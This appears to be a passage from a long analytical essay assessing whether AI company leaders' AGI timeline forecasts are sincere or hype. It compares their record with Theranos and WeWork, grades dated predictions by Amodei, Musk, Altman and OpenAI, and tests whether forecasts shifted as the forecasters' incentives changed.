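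The appeal court upheld the dismissal in December 2025. The judges noted that Tesla had told drivers to remain fully attentive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025). They read Musk as claiming that a driver with the technology was safer than one without it, which is a much weaker claim than that the car drives more safely than a person. The ruling is not a precedent for other cases. The court also refused to reconsider it, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026). By April 2026 Tesla was trying to end another investor suit, which it called "nearly identical", according to Ruscoe's *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals* (2026).

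Tesla's customers got further by suing over the cars themselves. In August 2025 a judge allowed California drivers who had bought Full Self-Driving to sue as a group. One question they shared was whether their cars lacked the sensors needed for high-level autonomy, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drivers Can Pursue Class Action Over Self-Driving Claims, Judge Rules* (2025). An engineer can answer that by examining the cars Tesla sold them. The judge did not decide who was right, and she paused the case in January 2026 while Tesla appealed against the group action, as reported in Mealey's *Tesla ‘Self-Driving’ Cars Suit Paused For 9th Circuit Interlocutory Appeal* (2026).

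The investors' defeat does not show that Musk's dates were reasonable, because courts can dismiss a case about a forecast without deciding whether the forecast was a good one. The absence of a similar suit against an AI leader does not show that his dates are reasonable either. Listeners have to judge the forecasts themselves, using whatever they can check.

### What outsiders can check about AI models

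People could use Theranos's product, so the fact that they can use AI companies' products does not set those companies apart. From late 2013, patients could buy Theranos tests at Walgreens, and many hundreds did. They got a number back but couldn't tell which machine had produced it or whether it was right. One patient learned that her positive HIV result was wrong only because two later tests came back negative.

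Users can often check an AI model's work, which is the important difference from Theranos. A programmer can run the code it writes, and a mathematician can read its proof. Someone who asks it for medical advice is more like a Theranos patient, because a wrong answer may look as good as a correct one. But outsiders can test a released model on thousands of questions whose answers they already know. Marcus, for example, could judge GPT-6 Astra against his own definition of AGI. Investors who visited Theranos had no comparable chance to test the Edison.

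Competitors provide another check. Theranos claimed an ability that no other laboratory had, so its investors couldn't compare its results with those of a rival's machine. OpenAI's rivals have repeatedly built models about as good as its own. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released one roughly equal to ChatGPT at a fraction of the cost, as Wilkins noted. Some companies also publish their models' weights, so outsiders can run those models on their own computers and confirm that the models themselves produce the results. If the abilities of current models were fake, several competing companies would have to be faking them at once. But rivals who use similar methods could all run into the same obstacle on the way to AGI, so their agreement is much better evidence of what today's models can do than of when AGI will arrive.

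Theranos faked its independent validation, whereas outside groups have tested some AI companies' models. METR, for example, measured Anthropic's Mythos preview on METR's own set of software tasks. But some results come from the companies themselves, such as Astra's FrontierMath score, which OpenAI announced.

Theranos also had trouble keeping important customers. Pfizer lost interest after its early study, and Walgreens scaled back partly because staff were drawing so much of the blood from patients' arms in the traditional way. AI companies mostly charge by the month or by usage, so a customer who finds a model useless can stop paying quickly. Outsiders can also check AI companies' sales better than they could check those of Theranos, which told one investor that it had earned $200 million from the Defense Department when its revenue for 2012 and 2013 was zero. Anthropic, by contrast, had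 to give investors audited accounts before it listed its shares. Repeat sales show that customers find current models useful, but not that AGI is near, because a company can earn a great deal from a tool that never gets much better.

Employees' complaints also differed. The people who ran Theranos's machine said it didn't work, while Jacob Coxon left Anthropic worried that its technology would work too well. He could be wrong about the future, and AI employees have a financial interest in their companies' success. But if the models' abilities were a Theranos-style fraud, many thousands of employees and customers would have to miss it or keep quiet.

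### What remains as hard to check

These checks work for models that outsiders can use, but they are much less useful for testing a chief executive's claims about a model his company has not released. When OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score before releasing the model, the public had to rely on the company's description. Altman once wrote, apparently as a joke, that AGI had "been achieved internally". If he had meant it, nobody outside OpenAI could have tested the claim.

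A company that measures its own model also decides which tests to publish, how many attempts to allow and how much computing power to use on each answer, and outsiders may not see those choices. The graph that alarmed Marcus was worse, because it didn't show what had been measured. Such a graph deserves almost no weight until its makers explain the vertical axis and publish the data. An unexplained result is a weaker reason for suspicion than a faked demonstration, but a listener who can't inspect either has little basis for telling them apart.

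Private reasons for expecting AGI soon are hard for outsiders to evaluate. A company may sincerely keep them secret for safety, as the organization in Jessica Taylor's essay said it did, and Theranos also had legitimate trade secrets. But outsiders could better evaluate the company's forecast if it let an independent group see its internal results, or recorded its researchers' forecasts and published them later.

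The length of the secrecy matters too. Theranos spent about ten years in stealth mode, then sold tests for two more before journalists exposed it. AI companies release new models every few weeks, so the public can often test a claim about an unreleased model within months. A leader whose earlier claims matched the released models has earned some trust for the next claim. This check doesn't work as well for an AGI date, because the leader's reasons for it can stay private until the date has passed.

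### Why WeWork is a different charge

WeWork leased buildings and rented the space out as shared offices. Investors valued it at $47 billion in early 2019, but its plan to list its shares collapsed that autumn. It had real offices and customers, but investors had paid far too much for the business. Marcus suspected the same of OpenAI, which he thought would struggle to justify its 2024 valuation of $150 billion.

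OpenAI's valuation could be too high even if Altman's AGI forecast were right. AGI might arrive in 2028, but a competitor might build it, or several companies might build it and compete until none made much profit. OpenAI could also earn enough from ordinary software to justify its valuation even if AGI were thirty years away. A fall in the valuation would therefore be weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, since investors might have lost confidence only in the company.

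Marcus did think the valuation depended partly on OpenAI winning the race to AGI, and soon, without a clear technological route to it. If he was right, a long delay would hurt investors badly. But the long delay is an assumption of that argument, used to predict a fall in the price. Judging whether AGI will take a long time requires looking at the technology and at the leaders' past forecasts.

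## How the leaders' dated predictions turned out

By late 2026, several of the leaders' deadlines had passed, so people could compare those forecasts with what happened. How accurate those forecasts look depends heavily on the scoring rules.

A prediction counts only if somebody recorded it before the outcome, with a date and a claim that outsiders can check. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei recalled that around 2019 he and his colleagues had expected models to earn billions of dollars and help people write code within five years. That would have been an outstanding forecast, but he described it afterwards. OpenAI's 2025 expectation that AI could make "very small discoveries" in 2026 has a date, but nobody defined "very small".

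A prediction is late if the event happens after the deadline, and wrong if it never happens. Until it is clear which applies, the forecaster has only missed the date. Who grades the prediction also matters, because a company that grades its own forecast wants a good result.

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 predictions by 30 people, including six by Musk and two each by Altman and Amodei. It can't show how often any of them is right, because it leaves out predictions that came true. It also includes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had given probabilities for AGI. Keenable graded him on an early date that he had thought possible, which is harsh on someone who stated his uncertainty.

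Jessica Taylor, who wrote the 2019 essay about the timelines "scam", now collects notable AI predictions every year and grades the old ones. In *2025 in AI predictions* (posted as jessicata), she graded eleven predictions about 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct and nine were false or mostly false. Eight of those nine overestimated AI, and the other, her own, underestimated it. Only two of the eleven came from company leaders, and she warned that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive progress.

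No one appears to have systematically studied how accurate AI company leaders' predictions have been. A good study would score every dated prediction a leader made, including the dull ones. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, does this for its own predictions. It has graded 69 since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. None of the leaders seems to keep a comparable record.

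### Nine predictions

The nine predictions in the table below aren't a random sample either, so the share that came true means little. Amodei made the earliest of his on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and the host, Dwarkesh Patel, judged it in a later interview on the show, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. NDTV's *Be Wary Of Sam Altman's AI Doublespeak* (2025) reported what Altman expected of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

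Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, assessed Amodei's coding forecast in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, as did Palazzolo and Drew in *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out*. Redwood Research also quoted Anthropic's official forecast in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Marcus gave one of the verdicts on Musk in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*.

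| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Grade | Judge or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2020 | "Vastly smarter" AI within five years | 2025 | Missed | Keenable |
| Amodei, Aug 2023 | In an hour's talk, "basically like a generally well educated human" | Aug 2025 to Aug 2026 | On time | Patel, on the Dwarkesh Podcast |
| Musk, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed | jessicata; Marcus |
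| Altman, Jan 2025 | Agents that "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Agents arrived, but with little effect | Amodei's estimates for coding |
| Amodei, Mar 2025 | "Three to six months" until "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | June to Sept 2025 | Missed | Redwood Research; Palazzolo and Drew; jessicata |
| Amodei, Mar 2025 | In twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | Mar 2026 | Missed, though hedged | Anthropic's figure for May 2026 |
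| OpenAI | An "automated research intern" | Sept 2026 | Met, by its own measurements | OpenAI |
| Musk, 2025 | AI "smarter than any human at anything", by next year "for sure" | End of 2026 | Not yet due | None yet |
| Anthropic, Mar 2025 | Powerful AI in "late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Not yet due | None yet |

### An hour's conversation

In 2023, Amodei made the modest prediction that within two or three years, a person could talk to a model for about an hour and find it much like a well-educated human. He added that such a model might not be able to take over most AI research, change how the economy works or threaten humanity's survival.

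In early 2026 Patel told him, "You were right." Patel was still dissatisfied, because he had expected that a system that could pass for an educated person would automate large parts of white-collar work. Neither man described a formal test, in which judges would talk for an hour without knowing whether they were talking to a person or a model. But the predicted ability was modest enough for an experienced user's opinion to be reasonable evidence.

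### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei's March 2025 forecast was much more specific and covered only a few months. If company leaders have useful private knowledge, it should help them most with a forecast like this. But he didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it, and whether the forecast came true depends on both.

Read most generously, the prediction applied only to Anthropic. In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. A month later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of its code, Amodei said he meant many teams, "not uniformly". Redwood Research, relying partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, estimated that AI was writing about half of the code that engineers merged into the company's shared software. The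 share would have been closer to 90% if it had included single-use scripts.

In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company-wide figure was between 70% and 90%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a figure of more than 80% of merged code for May 2026, fourteen months after the prediction. Anthropic would probably have said so if it had passed 90%. The milestone was taking at least three times as long as the four and a half months at the middle of Amodei's forecast range.

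If he meant all code everywhere, he was much further off. A study in *Science*, which Fortune described in the same article, found that AI was writing about 29% of the Python functions that US programmers put on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

Redwood Research also estimated how much the missed prediction should reduce trust in Amodei's forecasts. It took "three to six months" to imply about a 65% chance of success within six months, and so about a 35% chance of failure. Redwood's writer had expected failure and thought he would have outscored Amodei by slightly more than one bit, or a factor of two, so he must have put the chance of failure at a little over 70%. A listener who had trusted the two equally should now trust the writer about twice as much on questions of this kind, which is a meaningful difference, but one more forecast could cancel it.

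Amodei was right that AI would write a larger share of code. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code. By May 2026, someone who had assumed little would change was further from the truth than someone who had fully believed his forecast.

His later account of the forecast is harder to excuse. In early 2026 he told Patel that it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. Redwood Research was more worried by his failure to admit the miss than by the aggressive forecast, and noted that journalists had repeated the claim that it was "absolutely true". Listeners therefore shouldn't rely on leaders to judge their own forecasts, even when the forecast is a percentage that their companies can measure.

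### Agents at work

Altman wrote in January 2025 that agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. In an interview published the same day, he admitted that his earlier AGI date of 2025 had been "totally random". He then predicted AGI during Trump's term. In a column carried by NDTV, Parmy Olson wrote that such candour made his new guesses sound more credible than they were. The admission should lower confidence in the other round-numbered dates that leaders have given without reasons.

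Agents did arrive in 2025. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February, and the company's engineers began merging more code per day that year. Amodei's estimates suggest the overall effect was small at first. He told Patel in early 2026 that coding models were speeding up work by perhaps 15 to 20% in total, up from about 5% six months earlier, which he said was too little to matter. Amodei sells a coding agent, so he had no reason to understate these numbers. Patel also saw no sign of a "renaissance of software" more widely. Altman was right that companies would start using agents, but even in programming the material change seems to have come after his deadline.

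### Smarter than any human

Elon Musk told an interviewer in 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than the smartest human "in the next year", then extended the timeframe to "within two years", Quartz reported. Gary Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it would not happen by the end of 2025, and a chief executive offered $10 million.

Taylor graded a similar Musk forecast for 2025 "mostly false", because current models are far better than people at some things and worse at others. Marcus called it simply false. For a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, he had listed ten tasks that such an AI should manage, and he counts at most two as achieved. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on scepticism about AI, so he has an interest too. But he set the tasks about 18 months before counting, which makes it harder for him to change the standard.

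### The research intern

OpenAI had set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. On September 6, it announced in a post called *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had done so. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The computer security site Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition, which allows for human direction. The figure excludes failed tasks. If agents succeeded at 80% of tasks, for example, and needed help with more than half of those, they completed fewer than 40% of all tasks on their own.

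OpenAI chose and defined this goal, worked towards it and then graded the result. Meeting it on time shows that the company can plan its own research reasonably well a few months ahead. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI can predict when a much harder technical problem will be solved. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and an outside group would be a better judge of whether OpenAI meets it.

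### Did the AGI dates slide?

The sliding-date measure used for Musk's self-driving promises gives a slope of 0 to a forecaster who keeps to one date and 1 to a forecaster whose date slips a year every year. Amodei and Anthropic have made five forecasts of roughly the same thing, AI at the level of a Nobel Prize winner or a "country of geniuses":

| Said | Forecast | Said (*s*) | Middle of range (*p*) |
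|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | 2026 or 2027 | 2025.1 | 2027.0 |
| Mar 2025, Anthropic | Late 2026 or early 2027 | 2025.2 | 2027.0 |
| Mar 2025, Amodei | Two to four years | 2025.2 | 2028.2 |
| Early 2026 | One to three years | 2026.1 | 2028.1 |
| June 2026 | A year or two, if scaling laws hold | 2026.5 | 2028.0 |

The slope is 0.90/1.63, or about 0.56, so the date slipped nearly seven months a year. But with so few statements, critics and defenders can each get the slope they want by choosing which ones to include. In March 2025 Amodei's date was more than a year later than his own company's, and leaving out his forecast from that month raises the slope to 0.84. Leaving out the first two rows instead lowers it to about −0.15.

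Some of this variation probably reflects how a leader happens to answer on a given day. In 2025 Hassabis also gave two ranges for a demanding kind of AGI, three to five years and five to ten. A change of a year between two interviews therefore probably means little.

Readers in the Effective Altruism Forum thread under Benjamin Todd's essay had already argued about whether Amodei's date kept moving back. One pointed out that in 2023 he had expected something that "sure sounded a lot like AGI" in two to three years, and that 20 months later he was still saying two to three years. The predicted date would then be moving back as fast as time passed, which the reader compared with Musk's promises about self-driving. Others replied that talking like an educated person for an hour differs from doing original scientific research, so Amodei could reasonably date them separately. The critic answered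 that a "generally well-educated human" and a "highly intelligent" person sound much the same.

The 2023 transcript mostly supports the defenders, since Amodei separated the conversational threshold from the ability to take over AI research. But the critic can point to his remark that he suspected several thresholds, including taking over research and matching the average worker's economic output, "will all come within a few years". If he meant a few years from 2023, the harder thresholds are now close to overdue. Adding the 2023 forecast to the table as if it were about AGI raises the slope only from 0.56 to 0.70.

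Musk's predicted dates for AGI have slipped more slowly than his dates for self-driving. In 2020 he predicted that AI would be vastly smarter than people within five years. In spring 2024 he said it would outdo the smartest human within two years. In December 2024 his date was the end of 2025, and during 2025 he moved it to the end of 2026 at the latest. If the 2020 and 2025 statements are placed at mid-year, the slope of predicted date against statement date is about 0.2, compared with 0.81 for self-driving.

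That doesn't make him a good forecaster of AGI. The slope measures whether a date changes, and a forecaster can easily leave a date alone while it is still years away. Musk's dates stayed close to 2025 until that year came, and then he pushed the latest one back a year in about six months. Anthropic's first official date isn't due until early 2027, so Anthropic's slope will be more informative by the end of that year.

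### How outsiders did

People outside the companies have usually underestimated progress instead. The expert panel's forecasts for FrontierMath and long software tasks, described earlier, both looked too pessimistic by late 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute has no obvious reason to belittle the expert panel it runs, but in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* it took recent benchmark results as a sign that the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

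Outsiders have had to move far from the forecasts they made in an older tournament. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes forecasts that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts finished in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. One question was when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The median answer was 2060 among the superforecasters and 2046 among the experts. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree by 2030 that AGI existed.

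In spring 2026 the superforecasters on the institute's panel gave a median of 2047 for AGI, if it arrives this century. Their definition was harder to meet in most respects than the one from 2022, so outsiders' expectations moved at least 13 years earlier in about three and a half years, a slope of about −3.7 forecast years per calendar year. The comparison is rough because the two groups and questions differ, but no company leader's AGI date has moved nearly as much.

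The outsiders' answers also depended on the question's wording. The 2022 superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. Soon afterwards, they gave only a 13% chance that AGI, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. Any criticism of Amodei for giving two dates in one month would also apply to these forecasters.

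Outsiders vary, and some have done better. At the end of October 2022, forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, expected a weak form of AGI in 2028 and a strong one in 2040. Open Philanthropy found that participants in a tournament with prize money on the same site underestimated progress on benchmarks, but they overestimated progress on several other measures. *AI forecasting two years in* graded forecasts for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and reported somewhat more optimism that experts can forecast accurately with some training and the right incentives.

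A 2016 survey of 352 AI experts is the best evidence that outsiders aren't always too pessimistic. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the experts predicted six milestones too early and six too late. The pessimism about benchmarks may therefore be limited to the past few years, when progress sped up and people kept extrapolating from the earlier, slower trend.

### The two kinds of error

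The dates the leaders missed were too early, by at least a factor of three for Amodei's coding milestone. Musk predicted AI smarter than any human within one year. By late 2026, nearly two years had passed without it, and his forecast could still turn out to be wrong rather than late. The panel expected progress on FrontierMath too late. In 2025, most of its members expected a.milestone that took little more than one year to take more than five, so they overestimated the time by at least a factor of four.

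Averaging the leaders' and outsiders' forecasts to get a date for AGI would be a mistake, because their errors concern different things. The outsiders' clearest errors are about tests with fixed questions and known answers, while the leaders' are mostly about work, such as how much code a company accepts from AI or whether agents change what companies produce. Both groups could be wrong if AI improves faster at tests than outsiders expect and slower at whole jobs than leaders expect.

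The panel defines AGI by performance in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its errors about mathematics are a good reason to move its 2050 median earlier, but we can't tell from them by how many years. The leaders' record on practical work is closer to what the definition requires, though it consists of a handful of predictions, mostly about programming. Tripling Amodei's "year or two" from June 2026 would give AGI between mid-2029 and mid-2032, but that multiplier is based almost entirely on one forecast about code.

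### From near milestones to AGI

A leader who correctly predicts a near-term milestone may have already seen the model that reaches it. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* During those months, an insider predicting what the next public model would do was partly describing a model that already existed. Nobody has this advantage when predicting AGI unless a company has already built it.

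Many near-term milestones would happen whether or not AGI was close. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance. She thinks the chance that AI would be writing 80% of Anthropic's code by mid-2026 is 90% if AGI is that near and 60% if it isn't. If the milestone is reached, her estimate rises only to 27%. A milestone can raise her estimate by much more only if she thinks it would be unlikely with AGI far off.

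In the 2026 interview, Amodei called his coding milestone, AI writing 90% of lines of code, "a very weak criterion". In the later stages he described, AI writes all of the lines, then does 90% of a software engineer's complete tasks, including testing and setting up systems, then does all of those tasks, and eventually demand for engineers falls by 90%. He thought AI was moving through these stages very quickly, but reaching the first is little evidence of how long the last will take. He was most confident about software and less sure about work whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

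Anthropic's official forecast for early 2027 is a more direct test, because it is about powerful AI itself. It describes AI that matches Nobel Prize winners' abilities in most disciplines and can work alone on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks. One reader of Taylor's list pointed out that this doesn't require Nobel-level discoveries, which usually take years. Redwood Research worried that Anthropic would be slow to admit a miss, and wanted the company to revise the forecast during 2026 if it no longer expected to meet it. Amodei's conditional forecast in June partly did this, since its earliest date was a few months later than the official forecast's.

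His own forecast from March 2025 runs longer, to March 2029, and he put his confidence at "70 or 80 percent". He therefore left a 20 to 30% chance that the date would pass without such models. If it does, that alone would not show that he had been hyping AGI, but it would make a third promise of "a year or two" much harder to believe.

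## Whether the forecasts change when the incentives change

A leader who misses his predicted date may still have been sincere, since honest forecasters are often wrong by years. Outsiders can test his sincerity by comparing what he predicts when an early date helps him with what he predicts when it doesn't. If fundraising drives his forecasts, he should predict later dates when he has nothing to sell, when he speaks in private, when investors could sue him for an error, or when he would lose money by being believed. If he would expect AGI soon anyway, his dates should stay about the same.

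Incentives rarely change without other things changing too, though. A researcher who leaves an AI company loses a reason to hype it, but also loses access to its unreleased models, and new public results keep coming out. So a change in one person's forecast is weak evidence that incentives were shaping it, while a forecast that stays the same when the incentives change is easier to interpret.

### Forecasts from before the money

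In December 2009, the year before he founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, Shane Legg wrote on his blog that for about ten years he had expected roughly human-level AGI around 2025. On December 31, 2011, he announced that he was leaving his forecast unchanged "once again". The forecast was a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, with its peak in 2025 and its mean in 2028.

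Those two figures fix the whole curve. Counting from the end of 2011, the mode was about 13 years away and the mean about 16. If σ measures the spread of the curve, then

mean / mode = exp(3σ²/2) = 16/13

so σ is about 0.37, and the median comes out at about 15 years. Legg was therefore giving roughly even odds that AGI would exist by the end of 2026, and an 80% chance that it would arrive between 2021 and 2036.

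In late 2025 Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. His even-odds date had moved by about a year in the fourteen years since 2011, a slope of less than 0.1 on the measure that gave Musk 0.81 for self-driving. Critics can get a higher slope by arguing that Legg now uses an easier definition of AGI. He expects full AGI, which could develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI. If he meant full AGI in 2011, his date slipped by five or six years and the slope is about 0.4.

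His incentives changed over the same period. In 2009 he had no company to fund. By 2011 he had a start-up with investors, including Peter Thiel, who liked ambitious technology. From 2014 he worked for Google, which could fund DeepMind many times over. He therefore had a financial interest when he wrote the 2011 post, but almost none when he wrote the 2009 one. Many academic researchers in 2009 thought talk of AGI was eccentric, so giving an early date could have lost him some respect.

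Legg's steadiness shows that he believed his forecast, but it doesn't show that he forecasts well. In 2011 he also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. No single system clearly did all that by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, which handled images, text and a robot arm with one network, appeared in 2022 and didn't process sound. People also remember Legg's old posts because DeepMind succeeded. Less is known about others who expected AGI by the 2020s and founded nothing, and some of them must have changed their minds.

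The early evidence is thinner for the other leaders. Hassabis has often said that he and his co-founders planned DeepMind in 2010 as a twenty-year project, which would put AGI around 2030. That fits his later forecasts, but he has told the story mainly in recent years, when it makes him look right. When Altman, Musk and their colleagues announced OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, they wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. Altman gave dates later, after OpenAI had begun raising billions. Critics would expect that order, although the models had also improved greatly by then.

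### What the founders wrote in private

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for allegedly abandoning its original mission, and the dispute made many of the founders' private messages public. The earliest message in the online compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* is one that Altman sent to Musk in May 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

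Jessica Taylor later described this story as a way of getting people to hand over resources, and Altman was telling it to a billionaire who soon became one of OpenAI's main donors. His private email could have been a sales pitch too, but he wasn't writing for the public, and he gave no date.

Two years later the founders fell out over who would run the company. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the structure under discussion could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. That was an odd objection to make to a man whose money they needed if they thought of AGI as a slogan for investors, though founders of ordinary companies also fight over control.

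According to OpenAI's (2024) timeline of its dispute with Musk, research progress in early 2017 convinced the founders that the computing power to build AGI would cost billions of dollars, and a for-profit company was the next step. If that account is right, their belief about AGI led to the fundraising, the reverse of what critics suspect. However, OpenAI wrote the timeline to defend itself against Musk, and it concerns what AGI would cost rather than when it would come.

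Some of the disclosures from the lawsuit favour the critics. Altman and Brockman had initially planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. He suggested $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. Fortune (2024) reported that the non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others. In a private journal from 2017, Brockman asked himself what would get him to $1 billion in personal wealth.

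None of these messages names a year for AGI, so they can't show that anyone gave investors one date and friends another. They make it fairly hard to argue that the founders privately considered AGI a fantasy, but a founder who expected it in 2045 could have written all of them.

### People who left

Daniel Kokotajlo is probably the best example of a forecaster whose incentives reversed. He resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as AGI approached. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it and told them they could lose their vested shares if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose shares he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the threat after it became public, so he kept the shares.

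His timeline did not get longer after he left OpenAI. In April 2025 he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027, which was about as aggressive as any forecast Amodei had made. In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, he had also written a detailed story about rapid AI progress. By November 2025 he was saying "around 2030" because progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, which is how a sincere forecaster should respond to such evidence.

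Kokotajlo now runs a non-profit that forecasts AI, and it would get less attention and probably fewer donations if he thought AGI was fifty years off. But that motive is much weaker than the one his OpenAI shares gave him to keep quiet.

The more recent resignations provide less information about dates. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to the website The State of AI, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that "the world is in peril". Both were clearly sincere, but neither remark is a forecast that can be scored.

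Former employees are also a poor sample of informed opinion. Many joined these companies because they expected AGI soon, and giving up the salary doesn't undo that selection. Journalists hear mainly from those who leave because they are frightened, while an engineer who decides that AGI is decades away and takes another job doesn't make the news.

### Sutskever and Altman

Ilya Sutskever's forecast got longer after he left OpenAI. In July 2023, while he was its chief scientist, he and his colleague Jan Leike wrote that superintelligence seemed far off but "could arrive this decade". He left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence the next month. By the end of that year he was saying the age of scaling was over. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that an AI able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away, or between 2030 and 2045.

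Each view suited his employer at the time. OpenAI was raising enormous sums to build larger models, so it benefited from the view that size was what mattered. Safe Superintelligence could afford far less computing power, and its investors needed to believe that a small team with a new idea could catch up. Critics can fairly say that his opinion of scaling followed his interests.

However, the trouble that several companies reportedly had with their next models in late 2024 could also have changed his mind. He was also still raising money. If fundraising leads founders to predict AGI sooner, it should have had that effect on him, yet his range runs fifteen years past the end of "this decade". His case is better evidence that interests affect which *method* a founder believes in than that they affect when he expects AGI.

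Altman is harder to defend. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Two weeks later, after rumours of a breakthrough had spread, he told his followers on X to cut their expectations by a factor of 100. Both statements could be true, because knowing how to build something isn't the same as having built it, but readers of the first could understandably have missed the distinction. He repeated the pattern in 2026. In August he gave a date only months away, and in December he gave none.

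He lost one reason to make AGI look close in April 2026, when OpenAI's payments to Microsoft stopped depending on AGI. Four months later, he gave his earliest date in years. If the contract had been driving his forecast, the date should have moved later. Perhaps the approaching share sale had replaced the contract as a motive, but a critic who finds a new motive whenever an old one disappears isn't testing whether incentives drive the forecast.

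### What the companies told investors under the law

Anyone selling shares to the public in the United States has to publish a prospectus, and investors can sue over false statements in it. The safe harbour that protected Musk's production targets doesn't cover a company's initial public offering. Giving an AGI date in a prospectus is therefore riskier for a company than giving one in an interview. Two of the three big AI listings had a public prospectus by late 2026. The third, OpenAI's, was expected in 2027, according to the technology analyst Michael Parekh.

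Musk had merged xAI into SpaceX in February 2026, so SpaceX's prospectus covers his AI business as well as his rockets. He had said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2026 "for sure". SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that June, has a glossary of several pages that defines a "lunar mass driver" and a "Kardashev Type II" civilization (one that harnesses the entire energy output of its star) but has no entry for AGI. The glossary defines a "frontier model" as a leading large language model "such as Grok".

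SpaceX was willing to give dates for hardware, and expected to start launching satellites carrying AI processors as early as 2028. Lawyers had toned down even those claims. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) found an earlier version of the filing "far more cautious" than Musk's public statements.

The omission slightly supports the critics, since a founder who was certain in public might have been expected to tell the people buying his shares the same thing. But no law requires a company to forecast AGI, and a sensible lawyer would leave out a date that could only cause trouble, even if the founder sincerely believed it.

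Liability didn't make SpaceX modest in general, either. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reported that the company's filing put the potential market for its AI business at $26.5 trillion, more than 8,000 times that business's 2025 revenue of $3.2 billion. SpaceX also warned investors not to rely too heavily on such estimates. The law apparently lets companies make very large claims about an opportunity as long as they don't promise a result.

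Anthropic wrote much more about very capable AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* reports that the company told investors about "Powerful AI" that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains", control laboratory equipment and robots, and work for weeks with almost no human help. This closely matches the AI that Anthropic forecast in 2025 for late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic evidently didn't switch to an easier definition when it became liable for what it said.

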